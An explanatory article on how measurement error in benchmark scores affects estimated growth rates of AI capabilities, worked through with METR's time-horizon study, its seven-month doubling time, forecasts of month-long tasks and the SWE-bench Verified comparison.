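# Reading AI capability trends from growth rates when scores are noisy

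## Scores, growth rates and measurement error

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, used to score one AI model after another. A single model's result is its point score, or level. An analyst can fit a line to the scores of successive models plotted against their release dates. The slope of that line is the growth rate, an estimate of how fast the models are improving.

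Scores and growth rates both contain error, and scores often contain more. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, puts the historical error bars on its best-known measure at about a factor of two in each direction, so a reported four hours could be anywhere from two to eight. A growth rate fitted to such imprecise scores can still be fairly accurate, because some errors raise or lower every score by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the growth rate. Errors that differ between early and late models do change the estimated growth rate.

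METR's measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Task length is the time a skilled human needs for a task. Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The four minutes refer to human working time, not to how long GPT-4 can work alone, and models usually finish a task much faster than people do. The horizon comes from a statistical fit rather than a direct measurement, so any error in the task lengths or success rates affects it.

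### Exponential growth as a straight line

Suppose five hypothetical models, released six months apart, have time horizons of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes. The successive gains are 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, so the curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph. The growth is exponential because the horizon is multiplied by the same factor, two, every six months.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-2 logarithms of the five horizons are about 3.3, 4.3, 5.3, 6.3 and 7.3, and each model adds exactly one. On a logarithmic scale the five points therefore lie on a straight line. In symbols, if a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months

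h = h₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/T.

The slope of the line is 1/T, where T is the doubling time. Here T is six months, so the slope is one sixth of a doubling per month.

### Percentages and log-odds

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, which is a poor basis for a growth rate. A score of 40% can double only once, to 80%. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the researchers who introduced the time horizon argued that a measure with a ceiling cannot show whether growth is exponential. A time horizon has no ceiling, at least in principle.

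One fix is to convert percentages into log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. A score of 73% has odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1, and 88% has odds of about 7.4 to 1 and log-odds of 2. So the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal on this scale, although the first is 23 percentage points and the second only 15.

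The choice of scale can create an apparent change of pace. Suppose a series of models gains exactly one unit of log-odds a year, so that its yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Someone who read only the percentages would see progress speed up for three years and then slow down for three, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

Log-odds are very sensitive to small score changes near the ends of the scale. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. One lucky answer near the top therefore changes the log-odds more than seventeen times as much as one in the middle. This contributes to the problems at saturation, when a benchmark has too few hard tasks left to distinguish the strongest models. The conversion also assumes a logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve would space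 the same percentages differently.

### Where the error in one score comes from

The usual way to think about a benchmark's error is to treat its questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds on this assumption. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the measured share and the share it would get on the whole pool) is

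√(p(1−p)/n).

If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

Scores have measurement error even when a model always gives the same answer to the same question, because they depend on which questions were sampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two such models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better, because another hundred questions from the same pool could easily have reversed it.

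Language models are also inconsistent. They choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two runs of one model, as *evalci* (2026) points out, can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Wang separates the run-to-run part from the part due to the choice of questions, and their variances (the squares of the standard errors) simply add:

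total variance = variance from the choice of questions + run-to-run variance.

Repeating a test reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from differences between runs. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Attempting each question six times instead of once cuts the total variance by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions and can be reduced only by adding more of them.

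The usual standard error also assumes that the questions are independent. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Published error bars often leave out such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small.

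METR (2026) regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in time horizons, larger than any choice of statistical method. This uncertainty makes a single horizon less reliable, but it may affect a growth rate much less because all the models face the same tasks.

### Which errors reach the slope

The standard way to fit a line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Write t for a model's release date, y for the logarithm of its horizon, and t̄ and ȳ for their averages. The fitted slope is

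b = Σ(t−t̄)(y−ȳ) / Σ(t−t̄)²,

where Σ means a sum over all the models. If each score has independent noise of typical size σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(t−t̄)².

The table takes the five invented models and measures them in three faulty ways. Horizons are in minutes.

| Release month | True horizon | Every horizon tripled | Independent noise | Error that grows with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
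| 0 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| 12 | 40 | 120 | 52 | 57 |
| 18 | 80 | 240 | 66 | 135 |
| 24 | 160 | 480 | 170 | 320 |
| Fitted doubling time (months) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

All three results follow from one fact about least squares: the fitted slope equals the true slope plus the slope of the errors. (To see this, replace each y in the formula by its true value plus an error e. The sum splits in two, and the second half is the slope of e against t.)

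Tripling every horizon is a constant-factor error, which leaves the growth rate exactly right. Since log₂(3h) = log₂ 3 + log₂ h, the error adds about 1.6 to every y and to the average ȳ. It therefore cancels in y−ȳ, and the slope doesn't change.

Real measurements contain errors of roughly this form. When several people have timed a task, METR combines their times with a geometric mean, and notes that an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. If that difference is about the same for short and long tasks, using the arithmetic mean would lengthen all the horizons by about the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested larger shifts on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis found that a systematic error as large as the spread between one person's time and another's moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in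 either direction, but that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tested.

Independent noise in the scores adds error to the estimated slope, but that error shrinks as the series gets longer. In the noisy column, the scatter around the fitted line is about 0.44 doublings, which gives any single horizon a 95% range of about a factor of 1.8 either way. With five models over 24 months, Σ(t−t̄)² is 360, so the standard error of the slope is 0.44/√360, or 0.023 doublings per month, which is large relative to a slope of 0.156. If the series extends to nine models over 48 months, the sum grows to 2,160 and the standard error drops to 0.0095, even though each score is as noisy as before.

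Lengthening the series reduces the standard error more here than adding models does. Placing all nine models within the original 24 months would have lowered the standard error only to 0.019. As a series of evenly spaced models lengthens, the standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of models raised to the power 1.5. But the true growth rate also has more time to change over a longer series, and if it does, a single straight line describes the series less well.

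The last column shows the dangerous kind of error, an uneven error, which differs between early and late models. It starts at zero and grows until the newest model's measured horizon is twice its true value. This error has its own slope of one doubling in 24 months, which adds to the true growth rate, so the estimated doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 6. Measuring more models in the same way would not help. The scatter doesn't reveal the error either, because the five points lie almost exactly on a straight line and the formula returns a standard error close to zero.

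An error of this kind would arise if newer models had been trained on more of the test tasks. It can also arise from differences between easy and hard tasks, because early models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks and late models' horizons on long ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, though the available data could not settle this. If so, their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the measured growth too slow.

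The choice of tasks affects the measured growth rate only if it changes some horizons by a larger factor than others. Tasks that are too easy for models at every length raise all the horizons by a similar factor. If only the longest tasks are too easy, mainly the newest models' horizons rise, so growth looks faster than it is.

So far the noise has been in the scores, the vertical direction of the graph. Noise in the explanatory variable, the one on the horizontal axis, behaves differently: on average it flattens the fitted line. Random errors spread the points out sideways, so the same rise in y seems to take a longer run of x. The fitted slope shrinks by the factor

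variance of true x / (variance of true x + variance of the noise).

If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated slope is 4/(4+1), or 80%, of its real size, and more data will not correct this.

The problem hardly arises for a trend over time, since release dates are known to the day. It would arise if an analyst plotted scores against rough estimates of the computing power behind each model. It also arises one stage earlier, in the curve that relates a model's success to task length, because the task lengths on the horizontal axis are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR reasons that this noise probably makes horizons too long for the most capable models, which are near the edge of the task set, and has little effect on earlier ones. If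 so, random noise in the task lengths produces an uneven error in the trend.

### From a growth rate to a date

Forecasters mostly want to know when models will reach some target. If the current level is L and it doubles every T months, then after t months it is L × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the target and taking logarithms gives the arrival formula:

time to target = T × log₂(target / L).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go, and T is how long each one takes.

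If the true level is lower than the measured one by a factor of k, reaching the target takes log₂ k more doublings. With a doubling time of T, this makes the projected date later by T × log₂ k. Correcting a twofold overestimate therefore makes the date later by exactly one doubling time, however far off the target is. Correcting a tenfold overestimate makes it later by 3.3 doubling times, which is about 23 months at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or about 12 months if the doubling time were 3.6 months.

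Errors of that size are plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares two reasonable meanings of an 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. The first is based on a task of average difficulty for its length. The second is based on a random task of that length, and it is shorter by roughly a factor of ten because some tasks are much harder than average. A forecaster who used the wrong one would be off by a year or two, if the gap is about the same for all models.

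An error in the doubling time affects the forecast more than an error in the horizon, because it multiplies the whole wait. Kwa and colleagues considered o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a target of 167 hours, about one month of human work. Reaching that target takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release if each doubling takes 218 days. The wait would grow by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, and by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

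This advantage of the growth rate depends on how far the model is from the threshold. With eight doublings to go, a factor-of-two error in the doubling time matters eight times as much as a factor-of-two error in the level. With one doubling to go, the two errors matter equally, and closer than that the level matters more. A precise growth rate is therefore of little help to a policymaker who wants to know whether a model has already crossed a threshold.

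### Intervals for a score, a slope and a forecast

On a chart of AI progress, the interval around a point shows the uncertainty in that model's level, while the interval for the slope shows the uncertainty in the growth rate. The slope's interval can be narrow even when the interval around every point is wide.

The interval for a slope is the fitted slope plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For n models, the multiple comes from Student's t-distribution with n−2 degrees of freedom, as lecture notes from the University of Washington explain. It is close to 1.96 for a long series but rises to 3.18 for five models, because the scatter has to be estimated from so few points. The noisy column of the table therefore gives a slope between 0.082 and 0.229 doublings per month.

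To get an interval for the doubling time, the analyst inverts both ends of the interval for the slope, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does for several AI trends. In the invented series, this gives a range of 4.4 to 12 months around an estimate of 6.4. Inverting makes the range extend further above the estimate than below it. The same happens with real data. That paper estimates that the number of parameters in frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, doubles every 8.9 months, with an interval from 7.2 to 11.6. When the interval for a slope reaches zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

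A forecast needs something wider. The position of the line at a future date t* is uncertain for two reasons, the error in its overall height and the error in its slope, and the slope's share grows with distance from the middle of the data. LibreTexts' *Confidence interval for the mean and prediction intervals for a new observation* gives the standard error of the line as

√(SE_b² × (t*−t̄)² + σ²/n),

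where SE_b is the standard error of the slope. A prediction interval, the range for one future measurement, must also allow for the new score's own scatter, which adds another σ² under the root. MacEwan University's *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals* explains the difference with used cars: the average price of all seven-year-old cars is easier to pin down than the price of a particular one.

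One year after the last release in the series of nine invented models, the 95% interval is about a factor of 1.8 either way for the trend line and about 2.6 for the next model's measured score. Neither interval includes uncertainty about whether the growth rate will change. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to possible changes in the growth rate and to whether results on test tasks carry over to real work.

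These formulas assume that each model's error is independent of the others', which is false when all the models take the same test. The bootstrap is a common method that avoids this assumption. The analyst draws 200 tasks at random from a 200-task benchmark, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes every model's horizon and the slope from this resample. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the confidence interval. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts at each task.

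If every model is scored on the same resample, an easy draw raises all the horizons together and hardly changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in their trend than in any one model's horizon. But resampling captures only the variation in the data. If slow workers had timed all the tasks, every resample would contain their slow times, and the interval would not widen to reflect that error.

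Errors that models have in common also affect the reading of two error bars side by side. People often conclude from overlapping intervals that two models are equally good. Even for independent errors that is too strict a test. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a gap of 2.8 is already enough to be significant at the 5% level. When the models share their errors, overlap tells the reader still less. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

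√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between their scores question by question. The more the two models agree on which questions are hard, the larger r is and the smaller the error of the difference.

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions. One scores 65.5% and the other 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap, since the first starts at about 64.1% and the second ends at about 64.4%. But if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero.

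For time horizons the gain is smaller. Kwa and colleagues measured how much models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, after allowing for task length, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between models. METR says the error bars for comparisons between models are only a bit smaller than those for single models, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

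## METR's seven-month doubling time, 2019–2025

METR published the first long series of time horizons in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Both ends of that interval are within 20% of the estimate, whereas any single horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

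The seven-month doubling time comes from two curve fits. The first estimates each model's time horizon from its successes and failures, and the second estimates a growth rate from those horizons.

### From attempts at tasks to a time horizon

The study used 170 tasks from three collections, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Collection | Number of tasks | Human time per task | Example |
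|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that finetunes a language model run faster |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so METR could not estimate their horizons from the other two collections.

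To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. The three collections have more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no such times. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

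Each model attempted each task about eight times inside a scaffold, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer and shows it the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, even on tasks with graded scores, so an attempt that got halfway to the human standard on a RE-Bench task counted as a failure.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

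p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

t is the length of a task and p is the model's chance of success. For each model, the fit estimates the time horizon h and β, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

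p/(1−p) = (h/t)^β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest 50% horizon in the study, at 59 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 minutes is about four times 15, so β is close to 1. With β = 1, the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should therefore succeed on about two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

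Some tasks are variants of one another, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one can usually do the rest. The fit therefore weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so nine variants count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. METR replaced the estimated difficulty with the time humans take to complete each task. As a result, each model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models took the test, and it is measured in minutes instead of an abstract unit. However, any error in the human times directly causes error in the horizons.

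### From time horizons to a doubling time

The second fit is a least-squares line through 11 frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

log h = a + b × release date.

With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is 1/b. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but both fitted poorly. They judged that a curve with more parameters would probably fit the noise, since there were so few data points.

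METR calculated the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap, resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The middle 95% of the 10,000 resulting doubling times runs from 171 to 249 days. Drawing whole families matters because models tend to succeed or fail at the tasks in a family together. Drawing each task separately would treat near-duplicates as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

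According to Kwa and colleagues, the growth rate is fairly precise even though the horizons are imprecise because an unusually easy or hard draw of tasks produces errors that the models share. Success rates on individual tasks are highly correlated between models, at 0.73 on average. The correlation falls to 0.40 after adjusting for task length, because much of the agreement comes from all models doing better on short tasks.

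Shared errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the horizons of the oldest and newest models depend on different tasks. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds. That figure depends almost entirely on SWAA tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's depends on tasks of around an hour. If the hour-long tasks in the sample happened to be unusually easy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would rise and GPT-2's would stay the same. Errors therefore cancel best between models of similar ability.

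Over the whole series, the size of the rise probably matters more. The horizon rose from 2 seconds to 59 minutes in six years, which is 10.8 doublings, or one every 203 days. If GPT-2's measured horizon were double its true value and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were half its true value, the true rise would be 12.8 doublings, or one every 171 days. With both errors reversed, it would be 8.8 doublings, or one every 249 days. These two doubling times happen to match the ends of the published interval, which comes from a different calculation. So even opposite twofold errors at the two ends of the series change the doubling time by less than a quarter.

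### Checks on the growth rate

Since the 50% success rate is an arbitrary choice, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis at 80%. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter but doubled every 213 days, almost exactly the same rate as the 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the resulting delay at two doublings, so models can do 80% of the time what they could do 50% of the time about 14 months earlier.

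The agreement between 212 and 213 days is weaker evidence than it looks. As METR has since pointed out, the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. By the odds equation, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β). The two can grow at different rates only if β drifts over time, so their agreement mainly shows that the fitted curves did not become much steeper or flatter from 2019 to 2025.

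A second check, which used only models from 2023 onwards and dropped the SWAA tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days. The researchers had first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024. The error bars were very wide because the data spanned only about five doublings, so they created the SWAA tasks to extend the series back to 2019. The 191-day estimate agrees with the longer trend, but its error bars are so wide that a noticeably different rate would have agreed too.

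In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues added o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 with a horizon of about 110 minutes. This changed the doubling time estimated from the full series by 2%, to 207 days (with an interval of 166 to 240), and the estimate from the short series by 10%, to 172 days. The gap between the two estimates was still within the margin of error, though it fits with other signs that progress had sped up since 2024.

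For a third check, the researchers multiplied each task length by a random factor drawn from the spread in real human times. METR reports that this had minimal impact. These errors make some tasks look longer and others shorter, so they largely average out within each model's curve. They are also small compared with the range of task lengths, since the longest task is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Changing the weights of task families or the settings of the logistic fit also made little difference.

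Changing the scoring rule had a larger effect. When Kwa and colleagues gave models partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the growth rate, since longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores and the SWAA tasks never do. Partial credit therefore raises the newest models' horizons but not the oldest models'.

Some later corrections have also affected some models more than others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the logistic fit. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is small in a series of nearly eleven doublings but could easily distort a comparison between consecutive releases.

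The last group of checks tested whether the trend depends on how messy the tasks are. Real work often involves unclear goals, changing conditions or irreversible mistakes. The researchers gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 such features, and found that each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points at a given task length. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points after January 2023 in both the messier and the less messy half. So messiness seems to lower success rates without slowing their growth, at least within the range tested. The average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues would give a task like writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

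### Forecasting month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as the target of their forecast partly because new employees take about that long to learn how their company works and start producing economic value.

In METR's o1 example, the target is eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, slightly longer than the headline estimate, that puts it 4.8 years after o1's release. The table shows how different errors change the wait. The second and last rows are the paper's comparison, and the others apply the same formula.

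| Assumption | Years from o1's release to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Horizon of 39 minutes, doubling every 218 days | 4.8 |
| True horizon half as long | 5.4 |
| True horizon a tenth as long | 6.8 |
| Doubling every 171 days | 3.7 |
| Doubling every 249 days | 5.5 |
| Doubling every 436 days | 9.6 |

A halved horizon is a more likely error than a doubled doubling time, though the paper's comparison treats them as equal in size. A factor of two is an ordinary error for a horizon, but a doubling time of 436 days is far outside the interval of 171 to 249 days. Varying the doubling time within that interval moves the date by about a year at most, not much more than a factor-of-two error in the horizon does.

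A doubling time of 436 days is better read as a scenario in which progress slows, and the bootstrap can't estimate how likely that is. The paper's formal forecast has the same limitation. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, assuming that the long-run trend would continue and would carry over to real software work. They thought limits on computing power could slow progress, and that better training for long tasks or AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

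### Telling neighbouring models apart

Critics of the time horizon have objected that its error bars are too wide to be useful. They point out that the confidence intervals for the horizons of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though the newer model is plainly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of HCAST attempts in METR's tests, against 23% for GPT-4, and programmers noticed the difference in practice.

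One answer is that overlapping intervals are the wrong test, especially when the errors are shared. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a horizon of 18 minutes and GPT-4 has one of 5 minutes, the bottom of the range Kwa and colleagues give for chat models of its generation. If each interval extends a factor of two either way, they run from 9 to 36 minutes and from 2.5 to 10 minutes, so they overlap. The gap between the models is 1.9 doublings. If the correlation between their errors is 0.40, the margin of error on that gap is 1.1 doublings, and its interval runs from 0.8 to 3.0. This interval excludes zero, so on these figures the data do separate the two models.

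Short-term growth rates are still very uncertain, however. The two models came out 15 months apart, so a gap of between 0.8 and 3.0 doublings means a doubling time of anywhere from 5 to 19 months. The critics are right that the data provide little information about the pace of progress over a year or so, even where they are enough to show that one model is better than another.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One reader agreed that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other data. This reply defends the long-run trend better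 than the latest points, because if companies did start training on such tasks in 2025, only the newest horizons would be too high.

### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts by models, but it takes the length of each task as given. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also takes task lengths as given, and warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

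Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, refitted the trend to allow for error in the human task times. Only about 60% of METR's estimated task lengths fall within a factor of three of the measured ones. This error is larger than Korenblit had first assumed, but allowing for it changed the results little. The analysis is brief and informal, but it agrees with METR's own random-noise check.

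If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, even if the factor is very large. METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared them with the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, mostly because they didn't know the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If METR measured horizons in the maintainers' time instead, they would be perhaps 5 to 18 times shorter, and forecasts based on them would move 1.3 to 2.4 years later. The doubling time would stay the same as long as the ratio was similar for short and long tasks. METR's test on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, suggests that the ratio sometimes varies with task length.

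Kwa and colleagues describe an error in the human times that is larger for longer tasks. They counted only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Someone who would have needed twelve hours may have given up after three, so the successful times come disproportionately from fast workers. This makes the long tasks look too short and growth look slower than it was. The same would happen if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

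Short tasks have the opposite problem, because overhead makes them look longer relative to hour-long tasks. In recordings of 50 human attempts, people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead would raise the horizons of models like GPT-4 more than those of later models, again making growth look too slow.

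Companies now train models on large numbers of tasks that a computer can grade automatically, which creates a bias in the other direction. METR's tasks are similar, and METR says this makes it hard to build tests that don't overestimate performance on real work. Older models had much less of this training, so growth on the test may be faster than growth in practical ability.

By a rough calculation, if the hour-long tasks should count as two hours and the SWAA times are right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would double. The whole series would then contain 11.8 doublings instead of 10.8, and the doubling time would be about 8% shorter. In a series that covers only five doublings, like the one from 2023 to 2025, the same error would add a sixth and shorten the doubling time by 17%. A long series is therefore less affected by uneven errors, provided that the errors stay about the same size as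 the series grows.

### Kwa's view of the evidence

In January 2026, after horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, the paper's lead author, Thomas Kwa, wrote in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. METR also published the statement on its site.

Kwa still stood by the long-run growth rate, which he gave as one doubling every six to seven months, and by the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. He considered these the most important numbers in the paper, much more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. He was therefore not worried about the lower quality of the SWAA tasks, because he thought the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Those two values are 2.6 doublings apart, so the slope stays similar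 only because the series is so long.

He did not think a horizon of a given number of hours means people can hand all shorter tasks to an AI. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, and METR's data can't measure horizons at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

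A doubled time horizon does not mean twice as much automation. A model that needs people to intervene half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Working out how much AI speeds up research would require records of how people spend their time when working with it.

Kwa also wrote that the team did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were expensive. This left too little data for some analyses of subsets. He relayed a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

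## The same method on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks

Estimated human times have already distorted at least one growth rate. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects like Django and Matplotlib. A model proposes a code change for each issue, and automated tests check whether it works. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published results on this benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Their revised paper gives 143 days for METR's tasks, which widens the gap.

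The choice between these doubling times substantially changes a forecast, because the eight doublings between o1 and a one-month horizon take 1.5 years at 70 days each and 3.1 years at 143 days each.

### Mistimed tasks and the 70-day doubling time

Annotators sorted the SWE-bench Verified issues into four ranges by estimating, without timing anyone, how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. The ranges were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues set the length of every task to the geometric mean of its range's two ends, which came to 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes.

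They then hired engineers to do six of the tasks to check these lengths. Four tasks from the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes compared with the assumed 3.9. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour range averaged 131.6 minutes, close to the assumed 120. So the easiest tasks seem to take outsiders about eight times as long as the annotations imply, while the harder ones seem to take about as long as expected.

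This is an uneven error, because weak models' horizons depend mostly on the easiest tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared six models' horizons on the two sets of tasks:

| Model | Released | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.56 | 1.18 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 | 0.83 | 7.8 |
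| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 | 5.96 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.22 | 5.91 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 28.98 | 16.88 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 | 51.21 | 0.8 |

Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench horizon of 0.83 minutes is shorter than the length assigned to any task on the benchmark. The fitted curve puts the model's success rate below 50% even on the easiest tasks, so its horizon is an extrapolation.

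A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and about 155 days on METR's tasks, or 5.2 and 2.4 doublings a year. If METR's horizons are right, more than half of the apparent growth on SWE-bench Verified comes from the falling ratio of METR's horizons to those on SWE-bench Verified.

A rough correction shows that the mistimed tasks could explain all of this. Suppose that tasks labelled 3.9 minutes really take 32.9, that tasks labelled 120 minutes really take 131.6, and that the error shrinks steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. A 31-fold range of labelled lengths then covers only a fourfold range of real ones. Each doubling of the labelled length corresponds to only 0.40 of a real doubling (log 4 / log 31), so the doubling time rises from 70 days to about 170. The corrected horizons are all two to four times as long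 as those on METR's tasks, with no clear trend in the ratio, so the remaining error is roughly a constant factor.

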